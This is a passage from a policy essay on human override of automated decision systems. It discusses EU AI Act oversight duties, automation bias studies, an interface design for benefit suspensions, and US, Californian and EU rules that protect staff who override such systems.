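Engineers may act at level 1 before the evidence is complete. The other levels need a measurement that crosses a threshold the city has adopted. One such measurement is a disparity ratio:

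disparity = (harm to a group ÷ its baseline) ÷ (harm to everyone else ÷ their baseline)

In a power shortage, the harm is the electricity people did not receive, and the baseline is their demand. The suggested threshold of 1.2 is reached when a group loses 20% more than everyone else, relative to its demand. Mushkani also suggests a threshold of 30 minutes of lost accessibility within 24 hours, which could apply to a lift out of service. These defaults are illustrative, and each city would set its own.

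The fallback states have to pass tests before anyone can use them. In the fallback for a power shortage, the utility rotates cuts between areas, limits how unequal they can be, and spares clinics and lifts. A building in its fallback state maintains a minimum temperature and ventilation while vulnerable people are inside. Traffic lights return to a fixed schedule with regular pedestrian phases and priority for buses.

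Mushkani tested the idea in three computer simulations with synthetic data.

| Simulation | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power shortage over one day | Customers with medical or accessibility needs lose 14.22 MWh instead of 49.72 | Other customers lose 62.29 MWh instead of 26.78 |
| Community centre on a cold day | Older visitors spend no hours in the cold instead of two | 77 kWh more energy, about 1% |
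| Sixteen junctions | Median pedestrian wait falls from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds | Mean vehicle delay rises from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds |

In the power simulation, the disparity ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69 while the total shortage stayed the same. In the traffic simulation, the average deviation from the planned interval between buses fell from 1.59 to 0.87 minutes.

The results show what the fallbacks can do under favourable assumptions. The original power controller used a cost formula that disadvantaged the vulnerable customers, so any fair alternative would have compared well with it. In the power and traffic simulations, the override started automatically when a measurement crossed its threshold, so these simulations provide no evidence on whether a human controller or a civic board would use the override well, or at all.

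Mushkani also offers a proof that if a fallback keeps the disparity below the cap in every interval, the disparity stays below the cap over the whole period. The proof fails when the groups use electricity at different times. Suppose the vulnerable group needs 90 MWh in the first hour and the others need 10, and the utility cuts everyone by half. In the second hour the vulnerable group needs 10 MWh and the others need 90, and nobody loses anything. Both groups lose the same share in each hour, but over the two hours the vulnerable group loses 45 of its 100 MWh and the others lose 5 of theirs, a ratio of 9. A city that adopts the cap should also check it over the whole period.

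The time limits would also be useful for other kinds of override. An engineer can stop a system quickly because the stop expires within hours, and a longer stop needs approval from a body with more legitimacy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and decide not to use it in a particular situation. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to make the system halt safely with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well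 as the necessary support".

The word "authority" in these duties matters most for the caseworker, because an agency that forbids its staff to override the system could hardly claim that they have authority. But neither article sets a minimum time for each case, lists grounds for an override or limits who may reverse her decision.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this duty falls on only one of the right parties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working environment, which also cause the bias. They argue that Article 14 demands measures that work, so a warning notice may not be enough, and that deployers share the duty as far as they control the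 causes.

It would be hard to enforce. One wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check time stamps for decisions made suspiciously fast. Often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. In one of their examples, a hiring system's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the best group's. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's standard, but the employer may reasonably see no unfairness in such small numbers. The overseer has to decide whose standard to apply, and EU discrimination law may require something different from both.

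The Act also gives providers an incentive to encourage too much distrust of their systems. A provider who wants to avoid blame for automation bias can fill the screen with so many doubts that people reject good recommendations. This would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). The first is for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes decisions about public benefits, and the second is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A simple program that only compares two income figures under fixed rules may fall outside the Act's definition of AI, but an agency that runs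 one still needs a usable override.

### Why overrides go unused

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, deals with systems of both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The document does not interpret the law. It lists twelve assumptions that organisations make too readily:

1. The system will operate only under the conditions its designers expected.
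2. It will hand unusual cases over to a person.
3. Automation does not influence human judgement.
4. A decision is not automated if a human supervises it.
5. The human has the authority to decide.
6. Humans and machines work better together.
7. The human has suitable means to override.
8. Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
9. Oversight can make up for the system's defects.
10. The human knows what to do.
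11. The human is able to do it.
12. The human's intentions fit the task.

At Poland's job centres, several of these failed at once. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

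People may fail to override unfair recommendations even when no manager forbids it. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

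Extra steps also discourage people from overriding, but less visibly. Suppose that accepting a proposal takes one click, while overriding it takes a caseworker twelve minutes because she has to fill in a form and upload evidence. If she overrides five proposals a day, she loses an hour. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that requiring a justification only for deviations makes the system's output the default and leaves staff to defend any departure from it. Over time, people may challenge it less, even when they have good reasons. The argument is conceptual, with no new experiment to support it, but asking staff to explain both acceptances and overrides takes so little effort that an agency need not wait for proof.

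Even a well-designed override form can be useless if staff don't have time to use it. In Australia's robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review the debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Adding a button to reject notices would not have made those reviews any more thorough.

People also need information that does not come from the system. In a flight simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1992), which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist included an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down that engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. The pilots could have checked their other instruments, but a caseworker who sees only the program's summary of a file has nothing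 to compare it with.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people don't look at the contrary evidence available to them. In the strong form, they know about it but follow the system anyway, because they trust it more than themselves. Better access to the case file helps against the weak form, but a caseworker who has read that evidence and still defers to the system's score needs a different remedy.

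### Choices in the interface

One option is to let people judge the case before they see the system's output. In a mammogram study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 images alongside suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. A radiologist who has already written down what she sees at least has her own view to weigh against a wrong suggestion.

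Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found some support for this in an experiment with 199 people. They tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation should expect complaints. Deciding first also takes longer, and the EDPS suggests it only for non-urgent tasks.

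Another option is to let people adjust the output within limits. This addresses algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the algorithm does better than people. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, and rewarded them for accuracy. More people chose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference to how many people chose the algorithm.

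If people are content with very little control, as that last finding suggests, an agency can satisfy its staff with an override that is too small to help claimants. Limited adjustment is sensible for forecasts, where an algorithm is usually slightly wrong. But a caseworker who may change a suspension by at most 10% cannot preserve the full benefit for a claimant who should keep it.

A third option is to interrupt people with prompts. A reflection machine displays questions about a recommendation without making one of its own. The caseworker might be asked what else could explain the difference in income, or which facts about the household the program had no access to. A defeater is a signal that gives her a reason to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data, for example by warning that the employer's report is four months old. A rebutting defeater presents evidence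 for a different conclusion, such as a record showing that the claimant's job ended before the payment arrived.

Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias because they show the person the contrary evidence. They concede that both tools need time, that compulsory questions can become another box to tick, and that people who see too many warnings start to ignore them. They suggest that reflection machines should vary their questions and respond to what the person writes. How many prompts people can handle is an open question, and the answer probably differs between a hospital and a benefits office.

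Explanations of the output are a poor substitute for either tool. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. A caseworker who reads "income exceeds the declared amount" learns why the program flagged the file, but not whether she should suspend the benefit. Training may help more, since the EDPS reports research in which people who saw a system fail during training were less prone to automation bias afterwards.

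### A specification for suspending a benefit

The following specification combines these choices for the income-comparison program. It assumes that under the law the agency "may" suspend a benefit, which leaves the agency a choice. The figures are examples that an agency would have to test.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Who | The caseworker who holds the file can reject a proposal without permission. To suspend the whole benefit, she needs a second caseworker to agree. |
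| Grounds | In her professional judgement, the data are wrong or old; or they are right but do not show that the claimant has lost her entitlement; or suspension would leave the household without money for rent, food or medicine; or she has another reason and states it. |
| Time | Ten working days, which she can extend once to reach the claimant, and at least 30 minutes of working time for each file. |
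| Extent | She can reject the proposal, withhold part of the benefit, postpone the suspension or ask for documents. She can also correct the data. |
| What the system does instead | It keeps paying the last confirmed amount, including when nobody decides in time. It does not start debt collection, mark the claimant as a suspected fraudster or repeat the proposal from the same data. |
| Reason | She selects a ground or states why none applies, and adds a sentence or two, whether she accepts or rejects the proposal. |
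| Reversal | A team leader can reverse her after reading the file, in writing and with reasons, for future payments only. Nobody may issue a general instruction to accept proposals. The claimant can object to any suspension. |

The second caseworker reads the file without knowing what the first one concluded. The EDPS describes this as the parallel version of the "four-eyes principle" and notes that it reduces the influence of the first judgement on the second. Only full suspensions need this check, because they do the most damage.

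The screen first shows the claimant's declaration, the employer's report and any letters. The caseworker records a provisional view, and only then sees the program's proposal and any defeaters. But if she receives only files that the program has flagged, she knows what it proposed before she opens them. The agency can deal with this by mixing in some unflagged files.

Suppose an employer reported wages of €1,900 for March, but the claimant declared nothing and wrote that she had lost her job in February. The caseworker notes that the money may be a final payment and that she would keep paying the benefit for now. The program then shows its proposal to suspend the whole benefit, along with a defeater: the employer reported no wages for April. The caseworker phones the claimant, who sends a payslip showing that most of the money was unused holiday pay, which counts as income for March only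 under the agency's rules. The caseworker rejects the suspension and withholds €150 a month until the claimant has repaid the March overpayment.

If the program makes 600 proposals a month, spending half an hour on each takes 300 hours, or a little over two full-time posts, not counting second readings. An agency that cannot pay for those posts should set the program to propose fewer suspensions, for instance by ignoring small differences in income, rather than reduce the time spent on each proposal.

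## Protecting staff who override the system

A well-designed override is of little use to people who expect to lose their jobs for using it, as the ship's masters in CHIRP's report did. A protected override right therefore lets people depart from the system's output and shields them from punishment for doing so. Most attempts to write such a right concern health care, where both following a system and overriding it can injure a patient.

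### Blame in both directions

Suppose a hospital program rates a patient as low-risk and recommends checking him every four hours instead of every hour, but the nurse thinks he looks worse than he did that morning.

| | The patient is stable | The patient is deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the recommendation | Nothing happens | He gets worse unobserved, and the hospital asks why she did not use her own judgement |
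| She overrides it | Her other patients get less of her time, and her manager asks why she ignored the program | She notices in time, but her record may still show a departure from the program |

A clinician may get no credit for overriding the system even when she is right, because once the patient recovers, nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise.

A simple model shows how this affects her choice. Let p be the probability, in her view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let f be the blame she expects for following a wrong recommendation, b the blame for overriding a right one, and t a penalty for any override at all. If she thought only about blame, she would override when:

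p × f > t + (1 − p) × b, or equivalently p > (t + b) / (f + b)

If both kinds of blame weigh 10 and there is no general penalty, she overrides as soon as she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If her manager counts overrides and each one carries a penalty of 6, she has to be more than 80% sure that the recommendation is wrong. Nurses also care about their patients, so real behaviour will be less extreme. But this penalty still discourages a conscientious person from overriding when she seriously doubts the recommendation but isn't certain it is wrong.

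In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT described such a penalty at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth that managed rehabilitation care for older people in private Medicare plans. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimated how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. They wrote that managers told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, later tightened the target to 1%, and that staff who missed it risked discipline or dismissal.

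If the program predicts 20 days for each patient, a 3% margin is 0.6 of a day and a 1% margin is 0.2. Even if the target applies only to the average, one patient who needs ten extra days uses up the margin for about 17 patients at 3%, or 50 at 1%. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions. That could be true of the formal decisions, but a target can still make a guide binding without anyone ordering a case manager to follow it for a particular patient.

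In the same month, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that appeals overturned more than 90% of the denials that patients challenged, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The plan documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. Even if the estates win, the case managers will gain no protection, because the claims concern what the insurer owed its customers.

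### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect health care staff who override automated systems. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee.

Its definitions are broad. An override is any decision contrary to a system's output. The systems include software that derives patterns from training data and software based on clinical guidelines, so a simple computerized scoring checklist could qualify. The protected professionals include home health aides, non-employee doctors who may admit patients to a hospital, and people who decide whether an insurer will cover treatment. The definitions would therefore have covered a licensed nurse or therapist working as a case manager at a company like naviHealth.

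The definition of an adverse employment action is even broader. It covers dismissal, demotion, a more burdensome schedule, a poor performance review, a missed promotion and the loss of a chance to travel or work from home. It also covers any other action or inaction that leaves the professional materially worse off. This breadth is useful because a hospital can usually discourage overrides without firing anyone, for example by putting a nurse on night shifts.

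Employers would have to adopt a policy that keeps the system's outputs from replacing professionals' independent judgement. The policy would have to let professionals override an output "in a timely manner" if they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. It would also have to let them report outputs that often need overriding. Employers would have to tell staff about the policy and train them in how the system works and was developed, where it may be biased, and when and how to override it.

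Each employer would also need a committee that meets at least quarterly, with at least as many non-managers as managers and with members from any union that represents the staff. The committee would advise on the policies, review how the employer carries them out and suggest improvements. The employer would have to review these suggestions but not accept them. If a committee reported every quarter that nurses had no time to override the system, the hospital could comply with this clause by reviewing the reports, without making any changes.

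The bill requires the employer's policy to prohibit sharing data on whether an identifiable professional, or a group small enough to identify its members, followed or departed from the system's outputs. The data may still be shared to explain a decision to the patient or in legal proceedings, including malpractice cases, and the employer may still review how well the system performs. Because the prohibition is on "sharing," the bill does not clearly forbid a manager who already has access to the data from using it to rank her staff. But if courts read the word strictly, a hospital might be unable to give a senior nurse the records she needs to help a colleague who overrides badly.

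The central protection, in section 201, bars an employer from taking an adverse employment action against a professional "because" she overrides an output consistently with the bill's requirements. Section 202 also forbids retaliation against anyone who uses a right under the bill, complains about a violation, testifies, or discusses a possible violation with a co-worker.

Proving a motive is usually the hardest part of a retaliation case. The hospital might move the nurse to nights a week after she overrode the program and say it did so because she was repeatedly late. For complaints to the Department of Labor, S. 2997 uses the burden of proof from the aviation whistleblower law. The worker only has to show that her protected conduct contributed to the employer's action. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. The hospital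 would need to show that it moves other nurses to nights for similar lateness.

The nurse could also sue in federal court, but the bill applies the aviation standard only to complaints to the Department. American courts usually read "because" to mean that the employer would not have acted without the protected conduct, so she might find it harder to win in court.

The two parts of the bill have separate enforcement.

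| | Policies, training, committee and data | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Office for Civil Rights at the health department | Department of Labor |
| Can the worker sue? | The bill gives her no such right | Yes, and an earlier agreement to use arbitration cannot stop her |
| Penalties and damages | Civil penalties under existing health law | Up to $76,987 per violation and $769,870 for repeat violations; in court, up to treble damages, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for punishing an override or $10,000 to $100,000 for punishing a complaint |

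State attorneys general could enforce both parts. A court could reinstate the worker temporarily while her case continues, which may matter more to her than damages she might receive years later.

The bill has two large gaps. Section 303 does not protect staff from malpractice or negligence claims over care they gave by overriding an output. The opposite rule would be hard to defend, since a patient injured by a careless override has as good a claim to compensation as a patient injured by any other carelessness. But a nurse who hears that she has a right to override may not realise that it binds only her employer.

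The other gap is that section 201 does not protect staff who follow the system. Suppose that, in the model above, the bill removes the general penalty and halves the blame for a wrong override, leaving only the malpractice risk. If the blame for following a wrong recommendation stays at 10, the nurse will override once she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the recommendation is wrong. That threshold may be right when a patient could die unobserved, but it leads to too many overrides when the two mistakes are equally harmful. Halving the blame for following a wrong recommendation as well would return the threshold to 50%. The weights are invented, but they illustrate how protecting only overrides can bias staff towards overriding.

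### California's AB 2575

A California bill, AB 2575, tried to cover both choices. Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced it on 20 February 2026, and the California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored it. In her statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recorded in its analysis *AB 2575* (2026), she said that employers press staff to defer to systems that may be opaque or biased, and that staff then risk professional and legal blame when a recommendation they followed turns out to be wrong.

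The bill shrank considerably as it moved through the legislature. The committee's analysis sets out the early text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) is the June version, and GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the final version.

| | Early April | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the retaliation rule | Any scientific hardware or software used for care in a health facility | Automated decision systems and generative AI that inform clinical decisions | AI systems that aid decisions on the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment |
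| Information for staff | Detailed notice, usually 90 days before first use | An inventory and summaries on request | None |
| Ban on using technology to replace professional judgement | Yes | No | No |
| Forbidden grounds for retaliation | Overriding or complying | "Based solely on" an override or reliance | The same, with more detail on the worker's duties |

Supporters argued that staff needed both the freedom to override and enough information to use it. The nurses' association pointed out that hospitals use AI to score how ill patients are, prompt discharges and assign nurses' workloads, and that few state standards govern these uses. The committee's analysis illustrates the need for overrides with the case of a hospital that trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended sending patients with asthma home.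 These patients died less often in the data, but only because hospitals had always given them extra care. A nurse who knows this can see that the recommendation is dangerous.

Opponents included associations of hospitals, physicians, health plans and technology companies. They said the early definitions would cover basic medication alerts, note-taking software and scheduling. Technology groups also objected to the ban on replacing judgement. They argued that software that finds tumours in scans had been replacing part of radiologists' judgement for more than a decade, and that radiologists welcomed it. This was a fair criticism of the early text, and the committee dropped the ban and narrowed the definitions.

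The hospitals' main objection was that the bill would limit their control over bad decisions. In the California Hospital Association's letter to senators, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (18 August 2026), the coalition warned that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override outputs without review. It also claimed that a hospital would face liability for addressing a clinician's error through peer review or discipline, and so could do nothing about harm caused by an override.

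By June, the text already forbade only retaliation based solely on the override or reliance. It also preserved the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, meaning the care a reasonably competent professional would give. If the nurse overrode the program and kept checking her patient every hour but ignored another patient's alarm, the hospital could discipline her for ignoring the alarm. It could also act if no competent nurse would have overridden the program on those facts.

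The coalition was right that the two questions can be hard to separate. If the override itself was the mistake, the hospital will say it is punishing poor care, and the nurse will say it is punishing the override. After the amendments of August 2026, the final text addressed part of this difficulty by listing the worker's duties. These included following the employer's written procedures, but the bill excluded any policy that requires a worker "to accept, defer to, or refrain from overriding" an output. Without that exclusion, a hospital might have defeated the whole right by writing a procedure that requires nurses to accept the program's output.

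A hospital could still have tried to get around the bill with a less direct rule, such as requiring nurses to check "patients in the low-risk category" every four hours without mentioning the program that assigns patients to it. The Labor Commissioner, the state official who would have enforced the bill, would then have had to judge the rule by its effect rather than its wording.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

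AB 2575 also dealt with lawsuits by injured patients. In American injury law, a superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between one party's wrong and the harm, and frees that party from liability. Suppose a company sells a hospital a faulty risk program, a nurse follows its output and a patient dies. The company might argue that the nurse's failure to override the output was a superseding cause, and that it therefore owes nothing.

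The bill would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, including hospitals. California law already bars such defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Together, the two rules would have stopped them from escaping all responsibility by blaming either the machine or the person supervising it. This partly answers Green's complaint about vendors and agencies that blame the human overseer.

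Defendants could still have presented other evidence about causation and the comparative fault of other people. A jury might find the company 70% responsible and the nurse 30%. The bill's final version also expressly allowed defendants to show that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as warning the hospital clearly about the system's limits, and it excluded malpractice actions against licensed carers from the rule. The nurse could therefore still have been held partly responsible, but would have been protected from taking all the blame.

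Holding both the vendor and the nurse responsible seems sensible. Automation bias is well documented, so a vendor can foresee that a busy nurse will sometimes accept a wrong recommendation, and her acceptance should not excuse the vendor as an unforeseeable event. But if nurses bore no responsibility for following a plainly absurd output, they would have one less legal reason to look at the patient.

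### The veto

The legislature passed AB 2575 on 31 August, with a final vote of 51 to 16 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary of the year's health care bills by the law firm Holland & Knight, he did so because he considered the "solely based on" test impractical as a standard of evidence and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He still praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

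The first reason is sound, but the original bill did not contain the word "solely". The committee added it in April as part of a package of amendments to meet opponents' concerns. The change badly weakened the protection, because an employer almost always has a second reason. If the hospital moves the nurse to nights because of her override and her lateness, the override was not the sole reason, even if the hospital had tolerated her lateness for years. The test is also hard for honest employers, who cannot easily know in advance which mixtures of reasons are lawful.

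The second reason is weaker. The final text required the Commissioner to decide only whether the employer had retaliated, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. She could consider evidence that the employer had other reasons for its action. Labour officials routinely judge retaliation claims in fields where they have no expertise. An official doesn't need to understand sepsis to see that a hospital disciplined one nurse for an override but not three colleagues who made the same clinical mistake without the program.

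Some cases would still have been difficult. If no colleague had made a similar mistake, the Commissioner might have had to judge whether the hospital's concern about patient safety was sincere, which is hard without some idea of whether it was reasonable. The bill provided no medical panel to advise her. Amendments could have added one and fixed the word "solely", so the veto looks more like a reason to redraft the bill than to abandon it.

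*On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the governor signed seven of the nine AI bills that unions had backed, and that the two he vetoed would both have protected health care workers. One of the new laws, SB 947, may help staff who override systems. Holland & Knight explain that, from 1 July 2027, an employer cannot justify discipline or dismissal by software output alone, and a human must support the decision with other evidence. A hospital whose software ranks nurses by how often they depart from its recommendations will not be able to discipline the top-ranked nurse for her ranking alone. But a critical report from her supervisor may be enough additional evidence, and a supervisor who dislikes overrides can easily write one.

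### What AB 1979 leaves open

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, another bill sponsored by the nurses' association. The April version would have required health facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgement before approving such a decision, according to the California Assembly's analysis, *AB 1979* (2026). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows that by July the bill only required facilities to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that professionals kept their ability to exercise that judgement.

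The enacted law, summarised in Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also forbids health facilities and medical practices from letting AI independently perform clinical functions that require a licence, or letting it direct unlicensed staff in performing them. A clinic cannot, for example, replace its nurses with a chatbot that tells receptionists how to treat patients.

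The duty to take reasonable steps is much vaguer. It protects the ability to exercise judgement, and a nurse with 30 seconds for each alert still has that ability in some sense. A hospital might regard an on-screen reminder that staff make the final decision as a reasonable step. A regulator could demand more, such as enough time for each patient and access to the full record. Sheppard's account of the law mentions no list of required steps, so what counts as reasonable will probably depend on how the licensing boards apply the duty.

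The two bills would have complemented each other, since AB 1979 requires facilities to preserve professional judgement and AB 2575 would have given an individual a way to complain if her employer punished her for using it. Under AB 1979, a medical board handles violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek injunctions against unlicensed practice, but neither remedy gives a nurse her old shift back. She could plausibly argue that a hospital that punishes overrides has failed to take reasonable steps, but she would be asking a body that supervises professional conduct to settle an employment dispute.

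### Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive protects people who oversee automated decisions at companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. Article 10 requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee the decisions that their automated systems make or support. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. They must also be protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work. The EU's AI Act also requires overseers to have authority, but it contains no comparable protection against dismissal.

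Suppose a delivery app proposes to close a courier's account after ten late deliveries in a week. An office employee sees that a bridge was closed and keeps the account open. Article 10 already requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. If her manager then disciplines her because her team closes too few accounts, she should be protected, since she was doing the job the company gave her.

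The wording has an advantage over S. 2997 because it protects the exercise of an oversight function, which includes approving a decision after proper thought as well as reversing it. The company must also evaluate the effects of its systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If it finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent similar decisions, and if necessary change the system or stop using it. If an overseer reverses the same kind of mistake every day, there is therefore some chance that the company will correct its cause.

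Article 10 protects only the people whom the company has put in charge of oversight. A dispatcher who refuses to apply an absurd penalty to a courier may be unprotected if oversight is not part of her job. The article also does not settle who must prove why an overseer was dismissed, or whether a careless override counts as exercising her function.

Those answers have to come from national law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive's requirements into their own legislation. Even after that date, a worker generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private employer, because a directive binds the state. If a country wrote Article 10 into law late, or copied its words without naming a court or a remedy, an overseer dismissed by a delivery company may have to depend on ordinary employment law.

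### Collective agreements

Unions can also negotiate protection without waiting for a legislature. Nurses at large private hospitals in New York City won safeguards on AI in the contracts that ended their strike in early 2026. S. 2997 provides that nothing in it overrides collective agreements like these.

A contract has some practical advantages. The union and the hospital can name the specific program, say who may override it, and set a minimum staffing level so that nurses have time to do so. If management disciplines a nurse, the union can file a grievance and, under most American agreements, take it to an arbitrator. These agreements commonly require just cause for discipline, so the employer has to justify what it did, and the nurse does not have to prove a secret motive. The parties can also choose an arbitrator who knows how hospitals work.

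But the contract binds only the parties and ends after a few years. It cannot stop a software vendor from blaming the nurse in a patient's lawsuit. It also does nothing for a home carer or an insurer's case manager who has no union, and such workers are often the least able to resist a target. In the next round of bargaining, the union may have to choose between keeping the clause and winning better pay or staffing. A statutory right would not have to be renegotiated.

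### Drafting the right

A legislator who wants to improve on these texts can start from where they differ.

| | S. 2997 | AB 2575, final text | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected people | Health professionals, including those at insurers | Workers providing direct patient care | People whom a platform puts in charge of oversight |
| Protected conduct | Overriding | Overriding and relying | Exercising the oversight function |
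| Test for an override | Appropriate in the professional's own judgement, or necessary to comply with the law | Professional judgement within the scope of practice, with the standard of care preserved | None stated |
| Link to the punishment | A contributing factor, in complaints to the Department of Labor | The sole basis | Left to national law |
| Who decides | Department of Labor or a federal court | Labor Commissioner | Left to national law |
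| Claims by injured patients | Malpractice claims continue | Failure to override cannot free the developer or deployer completely | Not covered |

None of these texts deals adequately with the naviHealth target. AB 2575 would not have covered an insurer's case manager, because she does not provide direct patient care. S. 2997 would cover her, but she would have to link her dismissal to specific overrides, and the company could reply that it dismissed her for missing a numerical target. The contributing-factor test would help her show that the target and the overrides were connected. A simpler rule would forbid any target, bonus or ranking based on how closely a person's decisions match the system's output. Employers could still set targets for outcomes, such as how many patients return to hospital within a month.

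The rule should keep the standard of care but require the employer to prove that an override breached it. S. 2997 relies on the professional's own judgement that the override was appropriate, so hospitals have some reason to fear that they could not correct an incompetent nurse who sincerely believed in her decisions. AB 2575 kept the standard of care as a duty but did not make clear how that duty would interact with the protection. A better rule would presume that an override was acceptable unless the employer shows that no reasonable professional with the same information, time and workload would have made it. The test has to include workload because a decision that looks careless after an hour's study may have been reasonable for someone caring for eight patients at three in the morning.

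The right to override should cover reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Suppose a nurse overrides the system to keep checking a patient every hour, he turns out to be stable, and another patient falls while she is away. If a reasonable nurse could have made the same choice, the hospital should not punish her, though it may discuss the case with her and offer training. A right that covered only correct overrides would be nearly worthless, since nurses cannot be sure of the outcome when they decide. Good faith alone should not be enough, however, because a nurse who sincerely distrusts all computers and overrides every alert endangers her patients.

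The aviation standard in S. 2997 is the best available model for the burden of proof. A legislator could make it more concrete by asking whether the employer would have taken the same action if the worker had made the same decision without a system in place. A hospital is punishing the override if it suspends nurses who misjudge a patient against the program's recommendation but gives only informal advice to nurses who misjudge one on their own. The same question applies to a nurse who followed the program. If the hospital would have forgiven her for reaching the wrong conclusion unaided, it should not dismiss her for accepting that conclusion from a program it bought and told her to use.

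One way to address Newsom's objection about expertise is to divide the decision between two bodies. The labour authority would decide why the employer acted. If the employer claimed that the care was substandard, a small panel of practising clinicians from other hospitals would judge the care within a fixed time, such as 30 days. The worker would keep her post and pay until the panel decided, unless she posed an immediate danger to patients. For a benefits agency, the panel could consist of experienced caseworkers from another office. This would cost more than sending everything to one official, but the panel would be needed only when the employer challenged the quality of the worker's decision.

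Liability for harm needs its own clause, because protecting staff from their employer does not stop a patient or claimant from suing them. As AB 2575 provided, the developer and the employer should not be able to escape liability by arguing that a member of staff could have overridden the output. The employer should also pay a worker's legal costs and damages if a reasonable professional could have made the same decision to override or follow the system. Otherwise a nurse may keep her job but lose her savings defending a decision that her hospital agreed was reasonable.

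## Measuring how often and how well people override

An agency that designs a usable override and protects the staff who use it may still not know whether they use it well. The Dutch tax office checked its malice labels systematically only after the childcare scandal became public. To find out sooner, an agency has to record every case and check, for at least some, whether the person or the system was right.

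### The override log

If a program recommends granting or refusing emergency heating payments, for example, its override log would hold six entries for each application.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The system's output | Refuse; program version 3.2, using income data from March |
| The official's own view, if she gave it first | Grant |
| Final decision | Grant, full amount |
| Reason | The boiler broke down after the applicant had sent the form |
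| Time spent | 22 minutes |
| Later outcome | Added after six months: a routine check found no false statements |

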